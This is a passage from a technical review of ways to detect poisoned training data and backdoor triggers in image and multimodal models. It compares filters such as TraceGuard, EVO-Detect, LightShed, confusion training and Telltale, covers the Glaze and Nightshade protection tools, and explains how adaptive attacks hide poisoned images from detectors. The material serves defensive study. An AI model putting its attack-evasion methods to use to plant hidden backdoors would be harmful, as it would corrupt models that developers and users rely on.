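| Attack | Caption similarity | VDC | Huang, Erfani and colleagues | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
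| Patch with false captions | 97.4 | 98.4 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| BadCLIP++, designed for stealth | 26.3 | 89.7 | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary word plus faint image noise | 9.1 | 74.7 | 4.0 | 100.0 |
| Shadowcast, with plausible captions | 0.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons text | 93.7 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 91.3 |
| Average, poisoned pairs removed | 36.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 98.4 |
| Average, clean pairs removed | 4.6 | 23.0 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

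The 4.8% for the patch is no better than deleting pairs at random, and it is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.9986 that Huang, Erfani and colleagues measured for a similar attack. Their detector needs a model that has learned the trigger, and the newer comparison may have used one that had not. The 4.8% is weak evidence against their detector until someone tests both detectors on the same poisoned model.

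Removing most of the poisoned pairs does not always stop an attack. TraceGuard deleted 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP pairs, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% before filtering. In a separate test, deleting every poisoned pair reduced its success rate to 1.55%. But for 13 of the 19 attacks, the success rate after filtering was at most 1%.

### When TraceGuard fails

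TraceGuard's results depend heavily on the rest of the dataset. In the main test it found all the BadCLIP++ pairs, which, judging by the published removal rates, made up about 0.3% of the data. When Li, Xiao and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with different amounts of poison, TraceGuard found no poisoned pairs at any of the four rates they tried below 5%, even though it deleted 10% of the data each time. This is a serious weakness for web datasets, where an attacker is likely to control far less than 5%.

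TraceGuard's detection rate also depends on the choice of public encoder. It found every BadCLIP++ pair with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder but only 1% with ViT-B/16. For another attack, switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 raised the detection rate from 0% to 99.58%.

When a dataset contains several attacks, the program can miss some of them because it selects only one group to delete. In a mixture of patch and BadCLIP++ pairs, it removed all of the BadCLIP++ pairs but only 4.67% of the patch pairs. In a mixture of four attacks, it found the patch pairs but missed almost all of the BadCLIP++ pairs. Someone cleaning the dataset could run the filter repeatedly, but they would lose more clean data each time and wouldn't know when to stop.

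TraceGuard also deletes data from datasets that contain no poisoned pairs. It removed 5% to 10% of the pairs in clean single-source datasets and 20% of those in a clean mixture. In the mixture, it deleted 41% of the pairs from CC3M but under 6% of those from a set of COCO photographs. An overall average can hide the loss of a large part of one source, as with the frequency detector that flagged clean traffic signs.

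Attackers who knew how TraceGuard works had mixed success. For the attack that combines an ordinary word with faint noise, using two alternative wordings cut the share of poisoned pairs that TraceGuard detected from 100% to 12.67% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. Changing both the pictures and the text of BadCLIP++ hid 99% of its poisoned pairs but cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.40% to 8.07%. The BadCLIP++ result fits the idea that poisoned pairs need something in common to work, but the first result shows that an attacker can sometimes hide this common feature without weakening the attack.

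TraceGuard doesn't require training a model on the suspect data. Its main steps took three to four hours on about 590,000 pairs. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs or more slowly, but the researchers did not test TraceGuard on the hundreds of millions of pairs in a dataset like LAION-400M.

### Filtering data for models that answer in text

Companies also use data supplied by customers to fine-tune multimodal language models, which take pictures and text as input and respond in text. An attacker who poisons this data can make the attack work only when one trigger appears in the picture and another in the question.

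*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) describes a filter for poisoned data called EVO-Detect. It runs the fine-tuned model on each suspect example and records the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer. At each token, it measures how the model divides its attention between the picture and the text. It also measures how much the probabilities for the next token change when the picture is removed, and then when the text is removed. The trigger tends to determine the answer in a poisoned example, so these measurements differ from those of clean examples over several tokens in a row.

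EVO-Detect compares each example with typical values from a clean reference set. It then adjusts for a second set of harmless but unusual examples, such as noisy pictures, to avoid flagging them. After filtering, attacks with two triggers worked 5.2% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% for BYE and 71.8% for TCAP, two earlier filters that rely on attention alone. Both of EVO-Detect's reference sets must be free of poison.

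## Glaze and Nightshade: different noise in every picture, one tool behind it

TraceGuard relies on poisoned pairs having something in common, such as a phrase. Pictures that artists have treated with Glaze or Nightshade may have only the program that altered them in common. They can show different things under accurate captions, and no two have the same noise. Both programs come from a laboratory at the University of Chicago, and people have downloaded them almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge.

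### What the tools do to a picture

Glaze is for artists who don't want image generators to imitate their style. Imitation is easy because a generator can pick up a style from a small number of pictures. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how Glaze works:

1. It compares the style of the picture x with the styles of artists whose work is in the public domain.
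2. It picks a target style. A very similar style would give weak protection, and a very different one would require visible noise.
3. It repaints the picture in the target style, keeping the composition and most of the colours. The artist never sees this version, x_T.
4. It alters x slightly so that a network's feature representation of it moves towards that of x_T.

The last step amounts to finding the noise δ that minimises

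‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_T)‖

while the visible change stays below a limit that the artist sets. Here φ is the network's feature representation. (Martin and colleagues write that Glaze maximises this distance, which must be a slip, since the aim is to bring the picture closer to x_T.)

Shawn Shan, one of the developers, says in the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* that "we only need to change the style features". Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* gives the example of a picture that a person sees as a charcoal portrait but the model processes as something like a Jackson Pollock. A generator trained on such pictures should then produce the wrong style when someone asks for the artist's.

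Nightshade changes the subject that a model learns from a picture. Given a picture of a dog, it might generate a picture of a cat and alter the dog picture so that its features resemble the cat's. People still see a dog, and the caption "dog" is still correct, so this is a clean-label attack. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a prompt asks for dogs. Unlike a backdoor, the attack works on ordinary prompts, without a hidden trigger.

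Nightshade can poison a model with a small number of pictures. Ordinary pictures of a subject vary so much that their effects on a model partly cancel out, and Nightshade's pictures are designed to avoid this. In its developers' tests, 50 altered pictures of cars were likely to be enough to make Stable Diffusion SDXL draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. The damage spreads to related words, so poisoning "dog" also makes pictures of wolves and puppies worse.

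### Why averaging finds no pattern

Both tools compute the noise separately for each picture, so the pattern is sample-specific. The pixel changes that make a portrait resemble a Pollock to a network would have little effect on a landscape. According to the Glaze website, the dimension the tool works on also differs from one artwork to the next.

Suppose the noise at a pixel is 8 grey levels and is as likely to be positive as negative. Over 5,000 pictures, its average is typically about 8/√5000, or 0.11. In the earlier example of averaging, the pictures themselves caused an error of 0.85 grey levels, which would hide the noise. A uniform watermark of the same strength would still contribute its full 8 levels.

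The noise follows the edges and shading of each picture, so it differs between pictures but is related to each one in a similar way. Martin and colleagues compared the frequency spectra of clean and protected illustrations and 3D renderings. In a rendering of a hand, Glaze's changes were concentrated in the same directions as the hand's shading, and both tools behaved similarly on a cube and a tent.

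### How LightShed recognises the noise

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the tools themselves to learn this relationship in *LightShed*. Anyone can download Glaze or Nightshade, run it on a collection of pictures, and subtract the originals from the results to see exactly what noise it added. Someone who wants to remove the noise can therefore make as many training examples as they have time for.

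LightShed trains an autoencoder on such examples. An autoencoder is a network that condenses its input into a compact code and builds an output from the code. This one learns to ignore the content of a picture and output only the noise, so its output for a clean picture should be almost blank. The program then calculates the Shannon entropy of the output,

H = −Σ_v p_v log₂ p_v

where p_v is the share of pixels with the value v. A completely blank output has an entropy of 0. If 99% of the pixels are zero and the other 1% all have one other value, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. LightShed's default threshold is about 0.07, so a small amount of apparent noise is enough for it to flag a picture. To remove the protection, the program subtracts its estimate of the noise from the picture.

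Researchers also describe the noise from these tools as "low-entropy", meaning that it is more regular than the pictures it is added to. This regularity allows a network to learn the noise. The term is confusing because LightShed flags outputs with high entropy, but that test only checks whether the network found any noise.

On Nightshade, Foerster and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.98% and a true negative rate of 100%. At those rates, LightShed would miss two in every 10,000 Nightshade pictures and flag no clean ones. Some caution about the 100% figure is reasonable for web-scale datasets, because even a test on 10,000 clean pictures with no false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.03%. In a dataset of 100 million clean pictures, that rate would mean 30,000 wrongly flagged.

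Unlike spectral signatures, LightShed examines each picture separately, so it can find a single Nightshade picture among millions, before anyone trains on the dataset.

To examine how the trained network represents pictures internally, Martin and colleagues gave it nine pictures, each in four versions: clean, with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. On a two-dimensional map of the network's features, all the versions of a picture were close together. Within these groups, the clean and Nightshade versions were separate, while the two versions with Glaze overlapped. The tools' effect was therefore much smaller than the differences between pictures, and a search for the main groups in the data would probably have missed it. The test was small, and the researchers marked the groups on the map by hand.

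### Glaze and noise from other sources

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also works against Glaze and that a single network can recognise the noise of several tools. Martin and colleagues got more mixed results. They added six kinds of noise to the same picture, each through six masks at eight levels of opacity, which made 48 versions for each kind of noise. They ran LightShed on all of them with its original settings.

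| Noise added to the picture | Flagged, out of 48 | Share flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 48 | 100 |
| Nightshade | 45 | 93.8 |
| Random (Gaussian) | 37 | 77.1 |
| Glaze | 24 | 50.0 |
| Random, enlarged twofold | 20 | 41.7 |
| Random, enlarged fourfold | 0 | 0 |

The Glaze and Nightshade detection rates seem to describe noise that the masks had weakened, all on one picture, although Martin and colleagues present them as rates for ordinary protected pictures. They tested 288 combinations (6 × 6 × 8), and each percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number out of 48. LightShed probably finds more than half of ordinary Glaze pictures. In the text, Martin and colleagues also mention near-certain detection of Glaze noise, which contradicts their table. The results suggest that Glaze is harder to detect than Nightshade, but not by how much.

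LightShed is designed to detect the noise that protection tools add, but it also flagged plain random noise 77.1% of the time. Grainy photographs and poor scans might therefore cause false alarms that a test on clean digital pictures would not reveal. LightShed flagged none of the coarser random noise, so a protection tool that adds coarse noise might also go undetected, at least until cleaners obtain examples of it. Ao and colleagues' watermark detector had a similar weakness.

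Removing the noise can be harder than detecting it. Mist, another tool against style imitation, adds noise that disrupts the process by which a diffusion model turns noise into a picture. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the protection from pictures of cats with a version of LightShed that its developers had trained on Mist. They then trained one generator on the results and another on unprotected pictures, and asked people to compare the output. People preferred the output of the generator trained on unprotected pictures in more than 85% of comparisons, so LightShed had not fully undone the protection. Only 15 people took part, and a test with cats is weak evidence about artistic style.

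### Repeating a pattern and repeating a process

Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the noise looks different in each image, but "it's still the same process that is applied". A uniform watermark repeats the same grid δ in every picture, while Glaze uses the same procedure G to compute separate noise δᵢ = G(xᵢ) for each picture xᵢ.

A cleaner can recover δ by averaging marked images, given a rough idea of what clean ones look like. To learn the traces of G as LightShed does, the cleaner needs pictures with and without the noise, which in practice means having the tool. Glaze and Nightshade can't be kept secret because thousands of artists have to be able to use them. LightShed's method therefore works better against artists than against a careful attacker, who can keep the tool private.

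Cropping pictures shifts a uniform pattern, which spoils an average taken across them and can also stop a decoder from reading the pattern. Pleimling and colleagues destroyed the nearly uniform VINE watermark by cropping pictures by 0.7%. A network that recognises the local texture of a tool's noise should be less sensitive to position. Resizing may matter more. Enlarging random noise fourfold reduced LightShed's detection rate from 77.1% to zero. A cleaner can prepare for this by adding resized pictures to the training examples.

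**Compression** weakens fine noise and any trace it leaves, but it also weakens the protection, so it doesn't clearly help the artist. If compression destroys the noise, the cleaner no longer needs to find it, and if enough survives to mislead a model, a detector trained on compressed examples may also be able to find it. Newer tools put their noise where compression does less damage. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a protection against deepfakes that changes pixels by about 6 grey levels on average, mostly at low and medium frequencies. The structure of the noise survives JPEG compression at quality settings of 75 and 50. A detector trained on Glaze might miss such noise, but a cleaner with access to the new tool could train another.

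**New versions** of a tool can change G enough to make an existing detector unreliable. If the new version is public, the cleaner can download it, process the same pictures again and retrain the detector. The developers can therefore gain time with each release, but they may need a new method of computing noise every time, while the cleaner only repeats the same steps.

Much more randomness in the noise would make this kind of learning harder, but according to Fast Company Middle East, it could also make pictures unrecognisable to people. Foerster says her group has considered how to build much stronger protection, but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break it another way.

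### Raising the cost of unlicensed training

*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes Nightshade's developers as saying that their goal is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing becomes a viable alternative. They want to deter companies that ignore copyright and websites' requests not to copy their images, but they do not claim that Nightshade is impossible to defeat. In UChicago News' *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, developer Ben Zhao argues that generative AI would be impossible without the work of hundreds of thousands or even millions of people.

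By this standard, a detector makes Nightshade less valuable but not necessarily useless. The added cost per picture is probably small for a large company. Aubin and colleagues already ran two watermark detectors over more than 100 million pictures, and a third network would add little work. Someone still has to build the detector, update it and accept its errors, which is a bigger burden for a small project.

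The effect on artists also depends on what a company does with the flagged pictures. If the company deletes them, it protects its model and keeps the artists' work out of the training data, which is what most of the artists wanted. Detection then works like an opt-out request that the company has a selfish reason to respect. The artists lose only if the company removes the noise and trains on the pictures anyway.

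Time is a more serious problem for the artists. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2022 that people can't change pictures they have already published, while the methods for defeating the protection keep improving. An artist can replace the copy on their own website with one from a newer version of Glaze, but can't replace the copies that other people have downloaded. Someone who has such a copy can wait for an effective removal method. If there were a one-in-five chance each year that one would appear, the chance that a picture would still be protected after ten years would be about one in nine.

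The Glaze website cites this argument and says that the tool is "not a permanent solution". The argument is convincing about permanent protection, but temporary protection can still be useful. If nobody can yet clean the pictures, a generator trained on them this year will imitate the artist badly. If the artist earns a living from new commissions, even a few years of protection may be worth the effort. The tools offer much less to someone who wants to keep a picture out of training data permanently.

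### The contest in late 2026

Removing protection no longer always requires examples from the tool that added it. Pleimling and colleagues found that ordinary image-editing models, without extra training, could weaken or remove six different kinds of protection and watermark. In one test, they trained a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings with Mist's noise. A classifier put Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for only 1.3% of the generated pictures. After an image-editing model had processed the paintings, the share rose to 74.6%, though the classifier put Van Gogh first for only 4.1%.

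The researchers also tried to strengthen the protection by including an image-editing model when computing the noise. With a tool that protects photographs of faces, only 17% of the pictures in a small test stayed protected. None of the six methods was Glaze or Nightshade, so the results do not show how robust those tools would be.

Detectors are still useful alongside general editing models, because the models change the picture too. In the Van Gogh test, the protected paintings differed from the originals by about 13 grey levels on average, and the processed ones by about 27. A company that ran every picture in a dataset through such a model would also alter the clean ones, and would need much more computing than a detector takes. It would make more sense to run a detector first and process only the flagged pictures.

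In early November 2026, Glaze's page *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* announced no update aimed at LightShed. It offered version 2.2, whose announcement lists support for newer Nvidia graphics processors. Version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, but it seems to predate LightShed, since the page lists it below an award from September 2024.

TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". That is fair for an artist who expects Nightshade to go unnoticed, but too sweeping for Glaze, given the uncertain detection rates. Foerster and colleagues say they want to help artists get better tools. They share their code only on request and for research, according to LightShed's project page. This may delay others who want such a detector, but anyone can get the protection tools needed to make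 the training examples.

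## Triggers made to vary from picture to picture

Since about 2020, backdoor researchers have designed triggers that change the pixels of each image differently, as the noise from Glaze and Nightshade does, so averaging the images doesn't reveal them. Most of the early triggers of this kind still left clear traces in the feature representation of a network trained on images containing them.

### Warped pictures and computed patterns

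*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) points out that most earlier attacks used the same trigger on every image. Its attack, usually called ISSBA, uses an encoder network to compute a faint pattern for each image, much as learned watermarking does. *WaNet* (2021) instead bends the whole picture slightly, a distortion that networks learn easily but people are bad at noticing.

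A warp can follow one rule and still change every picture's pixels differently. Suppose it shifts a row by half a pixel, so that each new value is the average of the old value and the one to its right. In an even stretch of sky, nothing changes. In a row of 50, 50, 200 and 200, the second pixel rises by 75 to 125, while in a row of 200, 200, 50 and 50, it falls by 75 to 125. Over many pictures, the rises and falls cancel out. Averaging the warped pictures gives the same result as warping the average picture, which is so smooth that a slight warp barely changes it.

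Qi, Xie and colleagues tested older detectors on the ISSBA and warping attacks in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector found 80.3% of the ISSBA images but only 6.1% of the warped ones. It flagged 10.8% of the clean images in the warping test, so it did worse there than random flagging.

Activation clustering, which looks for two groups in the features of each class, found 93.1% of the ISSBA images and 94.8% of the warped ones, with false positive rates below 4%. The triggers' pixels differ from image to image, but the network has learned to respond to all of them in much the same way. Warped triggers were also easy to find in CLIP's features. Detection was less reliable on German traffic signs, where activation clustering and SPECTRE found none of the warped images, although SCAn found 93.1%.

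### Poisoned images that don't show the trigger

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the trigger never appears in the training set. A poisoned image looks like an ordinary picture of the target class and has the correct label, but slight changes to its pixels give it a feature representation like that of a picture from another class with the trigger patch on it. Training on these images moves the boundary between the two classes, so the model classifies pictures from the other class as the target class when they have the patch. Nightshade also uses slight pixel changes to make an image's feature representation resemble that of a different kind of picture.

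The researchers tested this on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. They retrained only the last layer of an already trained network. Its accuracy on pictures with the patch was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a network trained without the poisoned images. On ordinary pictures, the poisoned network was still right 98.2% of the time.

They then ran spectral signatures on only the target class, the one that contained the poisoned images. It flagged 135 of the 900 images. In eight of the ten pairs, these included none of the 100 poisoned images, and in the other two they included 55 and 8. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15, so in most pairs the method rated the poisoned images as less unusual than the clean ones.

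Part of the reason is probably that spectral signatures relies on training to turn the trigger into a large difference between images. Here every layer except the last was fixed, so the poisoned images had no effect on the features. Adapting a public model this way is common, so the result matters in practice, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch. Retraining more of the network also weakened the attack. In a version aimed at an earlier layer, accuracy on pictures with the patch was 50.4% when only the last layer was retrained and 64.6% when the last three were.

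### Breaking the assumption behind feature detectors

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all assume that a network trained on poisoned data represents the poisoned and clean images of the target class as two separate groups. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tried to break this assumption by altering training images, without control over the training itself.

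They suggest that the groups normally separate because the network responds strongly to the trigger, as Tran and colleagues had already described, and because it can handle the poisoned images with a separate rule that ignores their content.

Their attack also puts the trigger on some images that keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer determines the label. The network must also use the picture's content, which brings the features of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones.

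This would normally weaken the backdoor too. The attack therefore puts weakened triggers in the training images, with different images getting different parts or versions, and uses the full trigger only on the finished model. Suppose the content of a truck picture counts 6 points against the label "deer". A partial trigger adds 4 points in favour, so the network can fit the false label only with help from other details in the picture. The full trigger adds 8 points, which is enough to outweigh the truck content without that help.

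A weaker trigger is also harder to find, because the variance that the spectral signatures method detects grows with the square of the gap between poisoned and clean images. With 3% of a class poisoned, a gap of 8σ adds about 1.9σ², more than the natural variance in any direction. Halving the gap reduces this to less than 0.5σ², which natural variation can hide. Using different triggers reduces the gap further if they shift the features in different directions.

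In the main test, 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images had a trigger and a false label. The table shows the percentage of these 150 images that each detector removed. "Adaptive" marks the two versions of the new attack.

| Trigger | Attack success before cleaning (%) | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
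| Fixed blended picture | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| ISSBA | 95.3 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Adaptive blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After cleaning and retraining, the adaptive blend still worked at least 62.0% of the time and the adaptive patch at least 93.1%.

Varying the trigger's pixels was not enough to hide the poisoned images. SPECTRE removed every ISSBA image, even though each had its own pattern. ISSBA's images were more clearly separated from the clean ones (silhouette score 0.39) than images that all had the same faint cartoon blended in (0.26). The adaptive attacks scored about 0.1.

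Qi and colleagues also tested the parts of their attack separately. When the attack used the same set of different patches but no correctly labelled copies, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images. For the blended trigger, SPECTRE removed 67.3% when the attack used only varied and weakened triggers, and 28.0% when it used only correctly labelled copies, though that last version worked just 52.1% of the time. The combination was much harder to detect than either part alone, and most of the protection against detection seems to come from weakening the link between trigger and label.

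Detection also depends on which network the cleaner trains. These results come from a small ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights. In their other paper, Qi and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million, and SPECTRE found 90.2% of the adaptive blend images and 77.8% of the adaptive patch images on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs it found none of either. The four detectors therefore don't always fail, but a cleaner who doesn't know what the poisoned images look like can't tell whether a detector will find them with the chosen network.

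### What variation costs the poisoner

The adaptive blend worked 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the fixed version. Adding more correctly labelled copies hid it better but weakened it further, and with 450 of them it worked only 56.5% of the time. The adaptive patch's success rate fell much less on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs it was only 63.1%, compared with 99.5% for a fixed patch.

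The poisoner also has to alter more images. The adaptive attacks used 300 or 450 in total, while a fixed trigger needed 150. With 1,000 mislabelled images, however, the attacks became much easier to detect, because that many images with pieces of the same trigger teach the network a strong response to it.

Warping requires even more poisoned images. Qi and colleagues had to poison 2% of CIFAR-10, or 1,000 images, before it worked reasonably well. Gao, Peng and colleagues poisoned 5% and reached a success rate of 91.3% (*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, 2025), while a fixed patch on another network reached 97.1% at 0.5%. Hidden triggers worked well when the network had to distinguish only two classes, but 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 36% against a classifier with 1,000 classes, and 1,000 images gave 63.4%.

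Computing time is a minor obstacle by comparison, as making 100 hidden-trigger images took about five minutes on one graphics processor. Knowledge of the victim's model may be harder to get, since the researchers computed those images with the same kind of network they later attacked.

All these attacks need a trigger that still works once the model is in use, which gives defenders another chance to catch it. The hidden-trigger attack hides its patch during training but has to show it at this stage, when the adaptive patch attack also uses its patches at full strength. STRIP, a filter for models in use, blends each incoming picture with clean ones and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. It caught 99.0% of pictures with the full-strength patches while rejecting 10% of clean ones.

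An attacker can respond with a weaker trigger, but the attack then succeeds less often. Fainter patches reduced STRIP's detection rate to 35.0% and the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 59.7%. With a single patch, the detection rate was 5.3% and the success rate was 25.6%. An attacker using the adaptive blend doesn't need to weaken the trigger, because STRIP caught only 7.4% of pictures with the full trigger.

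### Changing how the network trains

The older feature detectors train a network in the usual way and then look for a difference between poisoned and clean images. Two newer methods change the training to create that difference.

Confusion training, from Qi and colleagues, makes the network unable to learn the normal content of the classes while leaving it able to learn a trigger. The cleaner first trains a network on the suspect data, then continues training on a mixture of suspect images and images from a clean reference set. The clean images get random wrong labels, which change at every step so that the network can't memorise them. The loss is

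[L(suspect images, given labels) + (λ − 1) · L(clean images, wrong labels)] / λ

where a large λ gives the clean images more weight than the suspect ones. The wrong labels destroy the connection between, say, the look of a deer and the label "deer". They don't affect the connection between a trigger and "deer", because no clean image has the trigger. If the network still gives a suspect image its listed label, the image is probably poisoned. The program repeats this for several rounds, each time removing images with a high loss, much as WaterMark Detector prunes its suspects.

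On CIFAR-10, confusion training found 96.5% of the warped images, all the ISSBA images and about 96% of the images from each adaptive attack. Its false positive rate was at most 3.5%. After cleaning and retraining, none of these attacks worked more than 2.2% of the time.

The method used 2,000 clean images, which don't need labels because the network's own predictions are good enough to use instead. With only 250, it wrongly flagged 21.4% of the clean training images in the adaptive blend test, though a network trained on the images it didn't flag was still 91.7% accurate. The choice of network also matters. With VGG16 and DenseNet121, results varied widely and the method often failed.

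*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) detects backdoors by training a network to have a low loss on clean reference images and a high loss on the suspect set, so that only the poisoned images should end up with a high loss. WaterMark Detector later borrowed this cancellation technique.

If poisoned images are rare, or the network learns them no faster than clean ones, training for a high loss acts almost entirely on clean images and overwhelms the aim of keeping the loss low on known clean images. ASSET therefore first runs a smaller version of the same procedure to pick out suspects, and raises the loss only on those. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the poisoned share is 0.3%. If the first step picks 1,000 suspects, including 140 of the poisoned images, the share rises to 14%. ASSET needs a small clean reference set but no labels for either set, so it can also check unlabelled data.

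### Following each image through training

Gao and colleagues do without a clean reference set. Their method, Telltale, trains a network normally and records the loss of every image after each pass through the data. It then has four steps:

1. Wait until the loss on validation images levels off, and discard everything recorded before that point. With warped triggers, this left roughly the last 25 of 120 passes.
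2. Use a small network to compress each image's remaining series of losses into fewer numbers.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to the result, which gives the amplitude (strength) and phase (position) of each wave in it.
4. Group the images with DBSCAN, a clustering program that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.

Simpler rules fail because poisoned images don't always have a low loss. In these experiments, poisoned images had a lower loss than clean ones when the trigger was an ordinary patch. Their loss was often higher than that of clean images when the backdoor worked only on pictures from one class, and always higher with Narcissus, a faint clean-label trigger.

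Two images can have the same average loss even if their losses change differently during training. For example, losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 over four passes average 0.3, as do losses of 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. Alternately adding and subtracting the losses, which measures the fastest oscillation, gives −0.8 for the first image and −0.2 for the second.

It is less clear why the Fourier step helps so much. Without it, Telltale's detection rate against a patch trigger was 83.3% and its false positive rate was 40.1%. A Fourier transform alone scales all distances between images by the same factor, so the improvement must come from separating amplitude and phase, or from a change of scale that happens to suit the clustering program's fixed radius.

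Telltale found 97.3% of the warped images and 97.2% of the ISSBA images, with false positive rates of about 0.2%. It missed 67 warped images, but the backdoored network didn't assign the attacker's label to 40 of them, so those 40 had contributed little to the backdoor. Gao and colleagues also compared Telltale with the other two methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate, in percent.

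| Test | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive blend | 65.3 / 24.6 | 93.5 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 2.0 |
| Backdoor for one source class only | 73.4 / 37.5 | 96.8 / 2.4 | 97.6 / 0.5 |
| Narcissus | 90.7 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 8.3 | 95.5 / 0.6 |
| No poisoned images | – / 37.0 | – / 6.6 | – / 1.2 |

Pan, Zeng and colleagues explain that confusion training fails on Narcissus because the attack's trigger is closely tied to the normal features of the target class. Training that erases those features from the network also erases the trigger. ASSET's false positives on clean data are a serious problem because most datasets contain no attack, and cleaning one with ASSET would needlessly discard more than a third of its images.

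At its rates in the adaptive blend test, Telltale would flag about 980 clean images along with 143 poisoned ones, but the flagged images would make up only about 2% of the data.

In each of these comparisons, the researchers' own method did best. Pan, Zeng and colleagues tested 56 attack settings and called ASSET the only consistently reliable detector, which doesn't fit the table above. Telltale's results also call for caution because the adaptive attack was designed to mix the feature representations of poisoned and clean images. An attack designed to make their losses move alike would be a harder test.

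Another defence ignores the trigger. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, start from the fact that a mislabelled truck still looks like a truck, whatever trigger it has. They group the images by appearance without using the labels, and a person names each group. A classifier trained on the suspect labels then predicts a label for every image, and images whose predicted label disagrees with their group's name are suspect. This should work against warping, ISSBA and the adaptive attacks, which all rely on false labels here. It can't find clean-label poison such as hidden triggers, for which Luo and colleagues suggest adding a detector like ASSET.

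### When detecting poison is equivalent to robust training

Instead of finding the poisoned images, a cleaner could try to train a network that no trigger can affect. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that under certain assumptions the two tasks are nearly equivalent. They define the robust loss of a classifier h on a dataset S as

L(h, S) = average over (x, y) in S of max over allowed patches p of 1[h(p(x)) ≠ y]

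The term 1[…] is 1 if the classifier gets the patched image wrong and 0 otherwise. An image therefore counts as an error if any allowed patch makes the classifier get it wrong.

If a cleaner can remove enough of the poison while keeping nearly all the clean data, minimising the robust loss on the rest gives a classifier that resists every allowed trigger. Conversely, the predictions of a classifier that resists every allowed trigger will usually differ from the false labels on poisoned images, so they can be used to identify which images to delete. A robust training method can therefore be used to find poison even if it has no explicit step for detecting it.

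The proof has several assumptions:

- There are only two labels, and the poisoned images have the wrong one.
- The learner knows the full set of possible patches, and none of them changes an image's true label.
- The robust loss has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a set of rules is, and there are enough clean images for that complexity.
- At most a third of the data is poisoned for the step from filtering to robust training, and at most a sixth for the reverse.

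A "patch" here can be any function that turns one image into another, so a warp or ISSBA's encoder would qualify. The theorem therefore still applies when the trigger varies from picture to picture, as long as the learner's set of patches includes that kind of variation. In practice this is the hardest assumption to meet, because someone cleaning a dataset rarely knows what kind of trigger an attacker will use. The theorem doesn't cover clean-label attacks, because their poisoned images carry correct labels, which a robust classifier would also predict.

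Manoj and Blum also prove that, with enough data, a learner who can minimise the robust loss will either get a classifier that resists the backdoor or discover that the dataset is corrupted. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the robust loss on the training data rose with the share of poisoned images. But minimising this loss can take too much computation, and they leave open which learning problems allow both efficient filtering and efficient robust training.
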